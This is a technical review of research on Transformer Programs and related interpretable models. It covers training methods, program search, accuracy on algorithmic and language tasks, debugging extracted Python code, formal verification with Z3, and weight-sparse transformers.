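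The architecture can clearly express a good solution, and training can learn the subtraction once the attention is set. Runs with a random predicate matrix in the first head did nearly as well as runs with all the attention set in advance, although Friedman and colleagues conclude that leaving even one attention component random makes training fail. Training does seem to get stuck on the other three attention components. A gate that reads the right variable is of little use until the predicate matrix and the later parts can use that variable, so gradient descent may get no early signal that the choice was a good one.

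### Adaptive Transformer Programs

One way to improve training is to change how the choices sharpen. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, blend Gumbel-Softmax with another function called sparsemax. Softmax always gives every option a positive share, whereas sparsemax can give an option exactly zero. Without noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 3 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0 under sparsemax. At temperature 1, the first option already takes everything. The blend is

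$$y=(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}}+\alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau_1-\tau}{\tau_1-\tau_2}$$

As the temperature falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, and sparsemax gradually replaces softmax. The aim is to explore many programs early and then settle on one. The paper's appendix sets $\alpha$ to 1 above $\tau_1$ and 0 below $\tau_2$, which would put sparsemax first and softmax last, but this looks like a misprint.

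Lai-Dang and colleagues also make the heads more expressive. Their categorical heads mix the usual predicate matrix with attention based on continuous scores. A small network sets the proportions according to how far the predicate's attention pattern is from a reference pattern, which starts uniform and becomes one-hot during training. Their counting heads add position information to the values they sum, so the results no longer have to be whole numbers.

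These additions complicate the claim that the trained model converts into a program. Lai-Dang and colleagues say the extraction procedure stays essentially the same, and their example code contains only ordinary predicate functions. It is unclear how the continuous scores and the network that weighs them would appear in the Python, or whether code without them would still behave like the trained model.

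The reported gains were largest on double histogram, where accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, and on frequency ranking, where the model lists the distinct tokens from most to least common. Accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the measure of program length fell from 1,334 to 894. The double histogram gain depends heavily on the baseline, because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for their original method, which is higher than the improved method's score. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 examples per task and Friedman and colleagues used 16,000.

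An ablation that switched the three changes on and off separately gave mixed results for the new sharpening method. On frequency ranking, using it alone lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61% but shortened the program. Adding it to the two attention changes raised accuracy from 78.62% to 80.80%. These differences of two or three points are hard to interpret because results depend so much on the seed.

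Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method and got a much worse result on frequency ranking. Mean token accuracy over five seeds was 64.98%, compared with 81.78% for ordinary Transformer Programs. Even the best adaptive model, at 68.91%, scored below the worst ordinary one, at 80.90%.

This comparison shows that the reported gains do not automatically carry over to another implementation and setup. It can't show which change was responsible, because Lee and colleagues switched on all three together and also modified the embeddings, the variables that represent the input. Lee and colleagues' models were also larger, with four layers of 16 heads, while Lai-Dang and colleagues searched over models with two or three layers of four or eight heads. A method may need different settings at a different size, and a reimplementation can differ from the original in ways that neither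 group noticed. The result is good reason to doubt that the method is a reliable improvement, but it doesn't refute the original experiment.

Lee and colleagues tried two other changes to training. One raised the temperature again during training, for three cycles in total, and mean token accuracy on frequency ranking was only 55.38%. The other added entropy regularisation, a term in the loss that depends on how spread out the choice probabilities are. Mean token accuracy on the addition task rose from 91.61% to 93.03%, but the previously strongest seed got worse. Those models also trained for twice as long on more data, so the regularisation may not have caused the improvement.

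### Searching without gradients

Another option is to avoid soft models altogether and search directly among discrete programs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, do this for C-RASP, a relative of RASP built around counting. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which computes a number or a true-or-false value at every position. The program accepts or rejects a whole string according to the value of its last rule at the final position. A program that recognises balanced brackets can be this short (in simplified notation):

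```
opened = count("[")
closed = count("]")
broken = opened < closed
accept = (count(broken) == 0) and (opened == closed)
```

Each `count` covers the positions up to and including the current one. For the string `[]][`, both totals are 2 at the end, but `broken` was true at the third position, so the program rejects the string. The same four rules work for strings of any length, unlike the position-by-position cases in many Transformer Programs.

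The search uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a small random change to a program and decides whether to keep it. The user first fixes the number of rules of each kind and the largest constant allowed. A change rewrites one rule, for example by swapping "and" with "or", adding a negation or replacing the whole right-hand side. Each candidate then gets a penalty:

$$E=1000\times\text{mistakes}+200\times\text{unreachable parts}+100\times\text{size}$$

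The search keeps any change that does not raise the penalty. If a change raises the penalty by $\Delta$, the search keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ again falls over time, but here it controls how readily the search accepts a worse program. Every candidate is already discrete, so the final program needs no conversion that could lower its accuracy.

With the published settings, the search should almost never accept a worse program, though doing so is meant to help it escape dead ends. The temperature starts at 1 and never rises, and the smallest possible increase in the penalty is 100, so the probability of accepting a worse program is at most $e^{-100}$. If the software used these values as printed, it in effect moved only to equal or better programs.

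The search still worked well on small problems. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 18 formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule such as "some a's followed by some b's". For each language they used 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 symbols and held back a fifth for testing. On 13 of the 18, the search found a program that classified every training and test string correctly, in about 2 to 90 seconds. The program it found for balanced brackets classified 99.5% of the test strings correctly. They can also pair the search with a formal checker, which supplies a counterexample whenever a candidate program breaks a given specification.

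They compared this with training ordinary transformers, which often took more than ten minutes and generalised poorly to longer strings. For strings made up of an even number of a's, a transformer reached 69.4% at the lengths it had trained on, while the search found a perfect program in under two seconds. But C-RASP has a built-in test for whether a position is odd or even, so the search already had the main operation it needed. Neither method did well on parity, where the number of a's must be even but other letters may appear too. C-RASP cannot express that language, and the best program found scored 82.5% on the test strings.

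Unlike a Transformer Program, the program this search produces comes from labelled examples alone and not from a trained network, so it shows what a transformer could compute, not what any particular one does. Jiang and colleagues say they know of no way to restrict a transformer's training so that a C-RASP program could be read out of it. Without gradients, the search also has to find useful changes by trial and error. This is manageable for programs with a handful of short rules, but a program for labelling names in news text has far more settings to try.

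## How accurate Transformer Programs are and where they fall behind

Transformer Programs are often nearly perfect on very small problems. Friedman and colleagues tested them on seven algorithmic tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 16 tokens in the two bracket tasks (one with a single type of bracket, the other with two) and at most 8 in the rest. The best program got more than 99% of the output tokens right on reversal, histogram, sorting and both bracket tasks. The best scores were 98.40% on double histogram and only 75.69% on frequency ranking. Each score is from the best program found in a search over several model sizes, with five random seeds per size.

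The problems are smaller than the 8-token limit implies. In Lee and colleagues' version of sorting, the start and end tokens take up two of the eight positions and the values run from 0 to 4, so there are 19,530 possible inputs. Friedman and colleagues trained on 16,000 examples. If their task had the same range, as seems likely from the sorting program they print, the training data may have included up to 82% of all possible inputs. In that case, a high score on the rest is weak evidence that the program would sort anything larger.

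### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

In their abstract, Friedman and colleagues describe Transformer Programs as "performing on par with standard Transformers of comparable size". That claim is reasonable for the smallest versions of most tasks, but not for the larger versions in their appendix. There, they doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16 and searched over layers and heads for both kinds of model. Standard transformers did better on all but the two histogram tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On the histogram tasks, the program's counting heads may give it an advantage.

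Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, repeated the test as students at Delft University of Technology. They kept the model sizes from 2023 instead of searching for new ones, and they give exact token accuracies for the programs:

| Vocabulary size | Maximum length | Reversal (%) | Sorting (%) | Frequency ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.74 | 99.98 | 82.07 |
| 8 | 16 | 62.84 | 99.12 | 74.75 |
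| 16 | 16 | 42.06 | 88.09 | 53.76 |

Accuracy on histogram stayed above 99.9% throughout. Its rule, which matches each token with itself, is the same for inputs of any length. Reversal needs a different source position for every combination of length and output position. A longer maximum length also makes the search much harder, because $k$, the number of values a variable can take, equals the maximum length in these tasks. A head has about 17 million possible predicate matrices when $k=8$ and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ when $k=16$.

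More training data improved accuracy on reversal but did not solve the task. With a vocabulary of 8 and a length of 16, accuracy rose from 41% with 5,000 examples to 78% with 100,000. With vocabulary and length both at 16, it peaked at 55% with 50,000 examples and then fell to 51%. Accuracy on frequency ranking stayed near 50% in that setting regardless of the amount of data.

Lai-Dang and colleagues reported better results on reversal for their adaptive version, with 83.11% accuracy at the larger length and 59.35% when the vocabulary was also larger. On sorting, they reached 87.6% in the hardest setting and said their method consistently beat standard transformers. But the Delft students had already reached 88.09% in that setting with ordinary Transformer Programs, so the adaptive method may not have contributed much to the sorting result.

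In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, another group of Delft students, trained programs on even longer inputs, with maximum lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40. They then tested the programs on inputs longer than those used in training. At the longer maximum lengths, the programs failed to learn reversal even on the training data. On histogram, they again did about as well on the longer inputs as on the training ones. For sorting, frequency ranking and double histogram, training on a wider range of lengths improved results on longer inputs, but those results always stayed below the ones on the training data.

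### Labelling names and classifying sentences

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on real text, using sentences from CoNLL-2003, a named entity recognition benchmark made from Reuters news articles. In this task, a model classifies each word as part of the name of a person, an organisation, a location or something else, or as not part of a name. Precision is the share of the names a model marks that are correct, recall is the share of the actual names it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

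| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The word-only baseline gives every word its most common label in the training data and ignores the rest of the sentence. The Transformer Program beats it mainly by finding more names, so it evidently uses context. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained the Transformer Program and the standard transformer again and got a similar result, with F1 scores of 75.8 and 66.6 respectively.

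The standard transformer is a weak comparison for the Transformer Program, though. In the second experiment it barely beat the 2023 word-only baseline. Both models started from GloVe vectors, which represent words by the words that appear near them in a large body of text, but they had to learn everything else from about 14,000 labelled sentences. Friedman and colleagues did not include a pretrained model such as BERT, which first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text how words combine. Their comparison therefore shows that the restrictions did little harm to a small model, but it doesn't show that a Transformer Program can compete with the systems people would normally use for this task.

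They also simplified the data by removing sentences of more than about 30 words and replacing every word outside the 10,000 most common with the same "unknown" token. Many names are rare words, so a model often had to label a name that had been replaced by this token. Both models used the same simplified data, so this does not make the comparison between them unfair, but their scores are not comparable with published results on the full benchmark.

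The text classification results have a different weakness. The four tasks were to classify questions by type, film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, and news items by topic. Inputs had up to 64 words, and the models averaged their final vectors over all positions before classifying. The baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses information about which words occur but not their order.

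| Task | Transformer Program (%) | Standard transformer (%) | Bag of words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 85.6 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| Film review | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Subjectivity | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| News topic | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |

On the last three tasks, all the models score within about two points of each other. A model can do nearly as well without any attention, so these tasks are a poor test of how much the restrictions lower accuracy. The question-type task is a better test, because the Transformer Program scored almost 11 points higher than the bag of words. It was 3 points behind the standard transformer, but in Lai-Dang and colleagues' repeat it was slightly ahead, 84.2% to 83.4%.

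### Counting only complete answers

All the algorithmic scores above are token accuracies, which give credit for partly correct answers. For example, the addition task presents 19 + 22 as six tokens, including a start token. Five output tokens are scored: two for the answer and three for filler. A program that outputs 31 instead of 41, with the correct filler, therefore scores 80%.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a much larger evaluation that also measured sequence accuracy. They trained 2,160 models, with 48 model sizes and five seeds for each of nine tasks. Seven of the tasks came from Friedman and colleagues and two from Oosterlaar and colleagues. The latter two were adding one- or two-digit numbers with and without "hints", which are letters that mark the position of each digit. The table compares the best 2023 scores with those of the selected models from this evaluation.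 Its last column gives the highest sequence accuracy Lee and colleagues list after trying changes to the training.

| Task | Token, 2023 (%) | Token, 2026 (%) | Sequence, 2026 (%) | Sequence after changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 |
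| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 |
| Addition | – | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 |
| Addition with hints | – | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 |

The stricter measure, which counts an answer only if every token is correct, hardly changes the scores on tasks that programs already did well on, but it greatly lowers the scores on the others. A frequency ranking program that gets five in six tokens right gives a fully correct answer only about one time in six, and the addition program almost never does.

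These results also come from selected models, and an average run does worse. Across the five seeds for the selected model size, sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on double histogram, from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and from 6.7% to 19.1% on frequency ranking. On addition without hints, three of the five seeds scored zero.

The later improvements came mostly from different training examples. For addition, Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length occurred, requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, and allowed variables to take more values. Together, these changes raised sequence accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%. A further recipe with more heads and a shorter training run reached 76.30%. The task is tiny, however, with at most 12,100 ways to write a sum of two numbers of one or two digits each. The recipe also allowed repeated examples and did not keep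 the test sums out of the training data. The model therefore got almost a quarter of the test sums wrong even though it had probably been trained on most of them.

The 57.60% for frequency ranking needs more caution because it comes from the soft model, not the extracted program. The model was also larger and had more training data, and its test set contained more ties than the one used for the 16.45%. The 90.50% for addition mentioned earlier was also a soft score, so it is not comparable with the 76.30%.

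Adding data or layers did not reliably improve accuracy. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of frequency ranking examples from 20,000 to 50,000 without changing their mix, mean token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%. On the task with one type of bracket, every six-layer model had lower sequence accuracy than the best model in the main evaluation. With two types of bracket, one of the five six-layer models beat the previous best by less than a percentage point, and the other four scored between 81.90% and 91.70%.

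### Failed searches and costly operations

A Transformer Program can fail at a task because training does not find a good program, or because any good program would need more layers or larger tables than the model has. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem. They say that for many of their tasks, a person can write a perfect Transformer Program that training fails to find. Reversal is the clearest example, since their models had three layers with eight heads each, far more than the known two-layer solution needs. The experiments with partly preset models, described earlier, suggest that training gets stuck on the attention settings.

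Work on ordinary transformers offers some support for this view. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small standard transformers on algorithmic tasks and rewrote them as programs in a version of RASP. They then removed every part of the program that the model's predictions did not depend on. For models that also worked on inputs longer than their training examples, this often left a short, readable program that matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs.

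Gradient descent can therefore find simple algorithms when it can adjust continuous weights. This suggests that the discrete choices in a Transformer Program make the search harder, although the two kinds of program are not equivalent. The language Huang and colleagues use keeps softmax attention and allows arbitrary real-valued matrices, so some of the short programs they found might become long as Transformer Programs, or be impossible to write that way.

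The permitted operations also affect accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues removed the counting heads and the other numerical parts, the best accuracy fell from 100% to 83.20% on histogram and from 98.40% to 55.89% on double histogram. Accuracy on reversal, sorting and the bracket tasks stayed above 99%.

To find out how much the harder tasks require, Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for seven of the nine tasks. Carries make addition difficult. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the next column, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. In 555 + 445, the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that add up to 9. The handwritten addition program passes carries from layer to layer and takes $n+2$ layers for $n$-digit numbers, so adding two 20-digit numbers would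 take 22 layers.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that this is the minimum, and there is probably a shorter way. Fast adders in computer hardware combine the carry behaviour of neighbouring columns in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each combination has two inputs, each with three possible values, so it would fit in a nine-entry lookup table. Loops are another option. *ALTA* compiles programs with loops into transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, and includes an addition program that works at any length. By contrast, a Transformer Program has a fixed number of layers, each with its own code.

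Frequency ranking is a bigger problem. A program has to count each value, sort the values by their counts and break ties in favour of whichever came first. An attention head cannot directly check whether one position comes before another, because it has no "less than" test. The handwritten program uses a lookup table for the ranking, and the table's size grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ with $V$ possible values. With $N=8$ and $V=6$ the table has about 262,000 entries, and doubling both $N$ and $V$ raises that to about 281 trillion. A more efficient program may also exist for this task.

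This table also limits what the handwritten program can reveal about training. The table has to read 13 variables: a count and a first position for each of the six values, plus the output position. The MLPs in the standard training setup read only two. Training could not have found this solution, so the poor scores on frequency ranking do not show that the search missed a program it could have found. Two-digit addition is closer to a fair test, because the handwritten program has four layers and so did some of the trained models. But the handwritten program assumes that every number has exactly two digits, while the trained models also had to handle shorter ones. Reversal remains the best evidence of a failure caused by the search alone.

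More flexible operations might reduce these shortfalls. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* builds on Transformer Programs but keeps plain numbers in its residual stream, which lets it handle tasks with continuous intermediate values. So far, it too has been tested on small algorithmic problems.

The largest tasks anyone appears to have trained a Transformer Program on are still the text classification tasks from 2023, with inputs of up to 64 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. In the algorithmic experiments, the longest training inputs had about 40 tokens. No one seems to have trained a Transformer Program as a language model on ordinary text, which would require predicting the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands rather than choosing among a few labels, as in the text classification tasks.

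## Reading, debugging and verifying the extracted code

The Python extracted from a Transformer Program runs in an ordinary debugger. A reader can pause it at any line and look up the value of every variable at every position, such as `tokens = 4`. An ordinary transformer usually runs as Python code too, so the same debugger works on it, but the reader sees only long lists of unnamed numbers.

Because every head reads named variables, a reader can also survey how information moves through a program without running it, although this doesn't show what the program does with that information. Friedman and colleagues did such a survey for their algorithmic tasks, using programs with three layers of eight heads. In the first layer, 83% of the categorical heads used `positions` as the key, so they chose what to copy by its position rather than its content. By the third layer, three quarters of the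 categorical heads copied the output of an earlier head or MLP.

### Sorting by rules of thumb

Friedman and colleagues looked closely at a sorting program with two layers of four heads. It gets more than 99% of the tokens right and takes up about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. One head in its first layer uses the current position as the query and the tokens as the key. Its whole predicate fits in a small table:

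| Current position | Token the head copies, if the input contains it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

If the input contains a 1, the head raises the score of the answer 1 at positions 1 and 2. If the input contains a 4, the head raises the score of the answer 4 at positions 3 to 6. This is a reasonable guess, since small numbers usually end up near the start of a sorted list and large ones near the end, but it is often wrong. For the input 4, 2, 1, 3, which occupies positions 1 to 4, the head raises the scores for the output 1, 1, 4, 4. The correct output is 1, 2, 3, 4, so other parts of the program have to outweigh the head at positions 2 and 3.

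Friedman and colleagues found that their learned sorting program uses a variety of heuristics, whereas a conventional sorting algorithm applies one rule to all the values. The sorting program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand, for example, counts how often each value occurs and adds up the counts from the smallest value upwards to determine the value at each output position. With the debugger, Friedman and colleagues also found a more elaborate mechanism in the learned program, in which a second-layer head reads the output of a first-layer head. Together, the two heads move a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues describe the solutions their models learn as a mixture of "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

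A larger sorting program trained by Lee and colleagues made a mistake that fits this description. It scored 100% on its sampled test set, but given six 3s, it outputs 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. A method that only rearranged its input could not output a 1 here, but one that adds up separate hints can.

One of the 2023 programs for checking two types of bracket has a part that is easier to follow. At each position, the program has to classify the string so far as balanced, able to become balanced or already invalid. One head copies the previous token. An MLP then writes the code 13 if the last two brackets are `(}` or `{)`, and a head in the second layer passes the 13 on to later positions. This circuit is useful because a string that contains such a pair can never become valid. However, it only detects mismatches between neighbouring brackets, so it misses the one in `({}}`. The printed code also has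 an exception at position 3, where the second-layer head matches the code 4 instead of 13, and the rest of the program has to compensate.

### Which words suggest a place

Friedman and colleagues examined how the program that labels names in news sentences distinguishes locations from organisations. The name alone is often not enough, since "Leeds", for example, can be a city or its football club. Working backwards from the classifier, they listed the features whose classifier weights differed most between the two labels. Many of these features describe the word itself, but one comes from the head that copies the previous word's `Var3` value. The words "at" and "In" share a value that raises the score for a location, so in "at Leeds" this head raises the score for the city.

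The explanation is short and plausible, and a reader can check each step in the code. But "match" has the same value, so it also makes the program more likely to label the next word a location. The head makes only one of many contributions to the score, and a reader would have to add them all up to know how the program labels a particular name.

Friedman and colleagues examined a single prediction in the program that classifies questions by type. The question begins "How many people" and contains "world", which by itself suggests that the answer is a location. A second-layer head usually copies a variable from the first or fourth position, where question words and their objects tend to be. At "world", it copied a value shared by "how", "when", "year" and "date", which raised the score for a numerical answer. The words "are" and "there" also have this value, so it corresponds only roughly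 to numbers and dates.

For more complex tasks, Friedman and colleagues suggest reading a program as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions" rather than as a single algorithm. This description fits all the examples above. A reader can therefore understand several functions well without knowing how the whole program will behave.

### An answer missing from the classifier

Lee and colleagues used the code to explain mistakes. One of their histogram programs got everything right on its sampled test set, but when the input is seven copies of 4, it outputs 6 at every position instead of 7. The obvious suspect is the counting. However, the code shows that the counting head correctly gets 7. The mistake happens in the last step. The file with the classifier's weights begins with this line:

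```
feature, value, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
```

The numbers are the answers the classifier can choose from. They come from the training data, where no example required a 7, so the program cannot output 7.

It is not surprising that the training data had this gap. The inputs consist of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, so there are

$$6+6^2+6^3+6^4+6^5+6^6+6^7=335{,}922$$

possible inputs, and only six of them contain seven copies of the same value.

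Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram model, with the same architecture but a different seed, on every possible input to find out how common such failures were. It got 42 wrong: all six inputs that require a 7, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which one value occurs exactly six times. The answer 6 was available, so the missing label explains only some of the errors. A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from all possible inputs would contain none of the 42 about 78% of the time.

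Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that about 45% of the examples came from a generator that favours large counts. In 60% of those examples, all values were the same, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the positions. They trained five new models from scratch, and the hard version of each model answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

This is the clearest repair so far in the work on Transformer Programs, but reading the Python helped only modestly. It mainly showed that the program counted correctly and went wrong afterwards. The failing inputs alone would have suggested adding examples with larger counts, and the list of possible answers is just as easy to inspect in an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues also didn't edit the code to repair the program, as a programmer normally would.

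The same approach worked much less well for sorting. With the original training data, five sorting models failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs, 11 on average. Adding examples with many repeated values fixed every input made up of six identical values, but raised the average to 48 failures. Smaller proportions of these examples gave averages of 101 and 230 failures. Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated difficult examples were crowding out other inputs, so they kept a varied set of ordinary examples and added the difficult ones to it. One of the five models then got everything right, the only success in about 30 retraining runs, but the average was 15 failures, still worse than with the original data.

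### A correct count and a wrong ranking

In the frequency ranking task, the correct answer for the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 is 4, 3, 1, because 4 is the most common value and 1 the least. A program that Lee and colleagues trained on the original data outputs 4, 4, 1.

They traced the second of these outputs. One of the program's heads counts the 4s in the input whenever the current position is 1 or 2, and correctly gets 4. The table separates what this count adds to the classifier's scores from everything else:

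| Contribution at the second output position | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 is slightly ahead of 4. The count lowers the score for 3 by much more, and the wrong answer wins.

The head's rule helps explain why. It treats positions 1 and 2 the same way, so the count adds the same amounts to the scores at both. These amounts favour 4 over 3, which is correct at position 1 but wrong at position 2. The program's other variables would have to distinguish the two positions strongly enough to compensate, and on this input they don't.

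However, the table doesn't show that the program would have been right without this count. It leaves out the answer 1, whose total of 10.887 is also higher than the correct answer's 7.310. Later heads and MLPs may also read the count, in which case the "other contributions" include some of its influence. Lee and colleagues point out that separating one term from the sum is not the same as removing the variable from the program.

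They trained some programs on data with more ties for the most common value, and one of these outputs 4, 1, 1 on the same input. At the second position, a head correctly counts two 3s. The classifier then subtracts 8.129 from the score for 3 and adds 2.142 to the score for 1, so finding two 3s counts against the answer 3. This moves 3 from leading 1 by 17.165 to 11.629 to trailing it by 9.036 to 13.771. These weights may still be useful on average, because training adjusts them together with the weights of all the other variables, but they have no simple meaning on their own.

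These traces explain two wrong answers but not how either program ranks values in general, and Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithms. Each program has 96 components, with 16 heads and 8 MLPs in each of four layers. The first program is 2,145 lines of Python and the second is 2,022, with the classifier's weights in a separate file.

Programmers routinely work with much longer code, so length alone would not be an obstacle. They can usually rely on functions with a stated purpose and ignore most of the code while reading one function. In the extracted code, a count can affect the answer directly and also change what happens in later layers. Lookup tables combine it with other values into arbitrary codes. Other inputs follow different branches, so a reader who has followed one input through all 96 components has seen only one path through each. Before analysing the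 code, Lee and colleagues had also decided to train on ties, based on which inputs the earlier programs got wrong.

### Proving that a program is correct

Sampled tests can miss rare errors, so Lee and colleagues also used a solver called Z3. Given a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, Z3 tries either to find values that meet all of them or to prove that no such values exist. A simplified version of the histogram error shows how this works. Suppose the true count $x$ is a whole number from 1 to 7, and the program outputs $\min(x,6)$. The conditions are then

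$$1\le x\le 7,\qquad \min(x,6)\neq x$$

and Z3 would return $x=7$. If the program could output 7 as well, Z3 would prove that the conditions have no solution, which means that the program is always right.

For a real Transformer Program, existing software translates all the operations of the hard model, including the classifier's weights, into conditions of this kind. It adds a description of the allowed inputs of one length and the condition that the output is wrong. For sorting, an output is wrong if it is not in ascending order or does not contain the same values as the input.

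If Z3 finds a solution, the software runs the extracted Python on that input and accepts it as a counterexample only if the Python gives a wrong answer. Otherwise it rules out that input and searches again, up to 20 times. If the search runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. If Z3 proves there is no solution, the program is correct for all inputs of that length, provided the translation is accurate and the definition of a wrong answer is complete.

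Definitions can be incomplete even for small tasks. The definition for frequency ranking left out the rule for breaking ties, so a program could have passed the check while putting tied values in the wrong order. The actual program failed the check anyway, on an input with only two values.

After changing the training, Lee and colleagues selected one program or model for each of nine tasks, and six of the nine gave at least one wrong answer. The reversal program had a sequence accuracy of 99.79% on sampled inputs, but it outputs 3, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3. The program for addition with hints outputs 107 for 9 + 99. The other three, for histogram, sorting and double histogram, showed no errors. The histogram and sorting results came from running the hard models on every input, not from the solver.

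The time Z3 needs to check the double histogram program grows quickly with input length. At a total length of seven (a start token and six values), Z3 took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes. There are only 46,656 such inputs, so this is about an eighth of a second per input, and a proof covering all of them at once had no obvious advantage over testing them one by one. At length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. The training data included inputs with eight values, one more than this check covered.

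Trying every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. There are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ inputs of length 16 if each symbol can take 16 values. A solver can in principle handle sets this large, but the times for double histogram suggest it may be too slow in practice. Neither method can show that a program works on inputs longer than those it checked.

C-RASP programs are easier to prove correct for all input lengths because their rules are the same at every position. Jiang and colleagues turn each count into a running total that goes up by 1 whenever the condition holds. They can then compare two programs on strings of any length with a model checker, a tool that tries to prove that a property holds at every step of a process. In one experiment, they started from a correct program for each of 18 formal languages and searched for a simpler one that accepts the same strings. In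 15 cases, they found a program and proved it equivalent within the 300-second limit. These programs did not come from trained transformers, and no method can settle every such question about C-RASP programs.

Natural language poses a further problem because nobody can write a complete definition of a wrong answer. A checker could still test a narrower property, such as whether changing an irrelevant word ever changes the label. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach with single circuits. The researchers used a model the size of GPT-2 and verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, with a proof covering 1,280 specified prompts. They first removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced some of its attention heads with small programs, so the result applies to the altered model, not the original. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes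 current proof and verification methods for neural networks as limited to small models.

### Executable code and understandable code

Friedman and colleagues call Transformer Programs "easy to interpret" in their abstract, but in their discussion they acknowledge that one might doubt whether programs, especially large ones, are easier to understand, and that learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". They concede the same in their slides, where they offer debuggers and other standard tools as the remedy.

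The abstract's claim is right in one important respect, because the code describes the hard model's computation exactly. A reader who traces a count from a head to the classifier is following the steps the model takes. Explanations of ordinary transformers are rarely this exact. When the histogram program failed, Lee and colleagues could rule out the counting head with certainty.

Code can be executable without being understandable. Writing out an ordinary transformer's multiplications line by line in Python would produce code that runs but does not explain how the model works. Transformer Programs are easier to read because each step is small and its inputs have names, but this helps less as the number of steps grows. A debugger does not remove that difficulty. It can show that a variable equals 4 at some position, but the reader still has to work out why the program computes that value.

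There is also little direct evidence on how well other people can read the code. Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested whether readers could use it to predict a program's answers, or whether they found mistakes faster than people studying an ordinary transformer. The evidence for readability consists of examples that the researchers chose and traced themselves.

One of these examples is a retrained histogram program, from the group of five models that got every input right. Lee and colleagues' handwritten solution to this task has a single layer, in which one head counts the matching tokens and a lookup table turns the count into an answer. The retrained program has four layers, each with two heads and two MLPs. Given seven copies of 4, it also counts to 7 immediately, but this count adds 8.769 to the score for the answer 6 and subtracts 7.019 from the score for 7.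 A later head sums these counts to 49, which adds 102.845 to the score for 6 and 192.605 to the score for 7. The answer 7 wins, by 67.800 to 54.409, only because of this sum.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that future training methods could favour more interpretable programs. Such methods would need to measure simplicity as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone does not favour the one-layer solution over the program that goes through 49.

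## Training a transformer with almost every weight set to zero

A weight-sparse transformer uses the same operations as an ordinary one, but the number of connections is restricted. Its attention heads average over positions in the usual way, and it has no named variables, predicate matrices or lookup tables. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, trained language models on Python code with a rule that forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. The paper also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

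The number of nonzero weights in a model is its L0. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested a less sparse model from OpenAI, in which about 99% of the weights are zero. They point out that only the nonzero weights need explaining, because the zeros contribute nothing.

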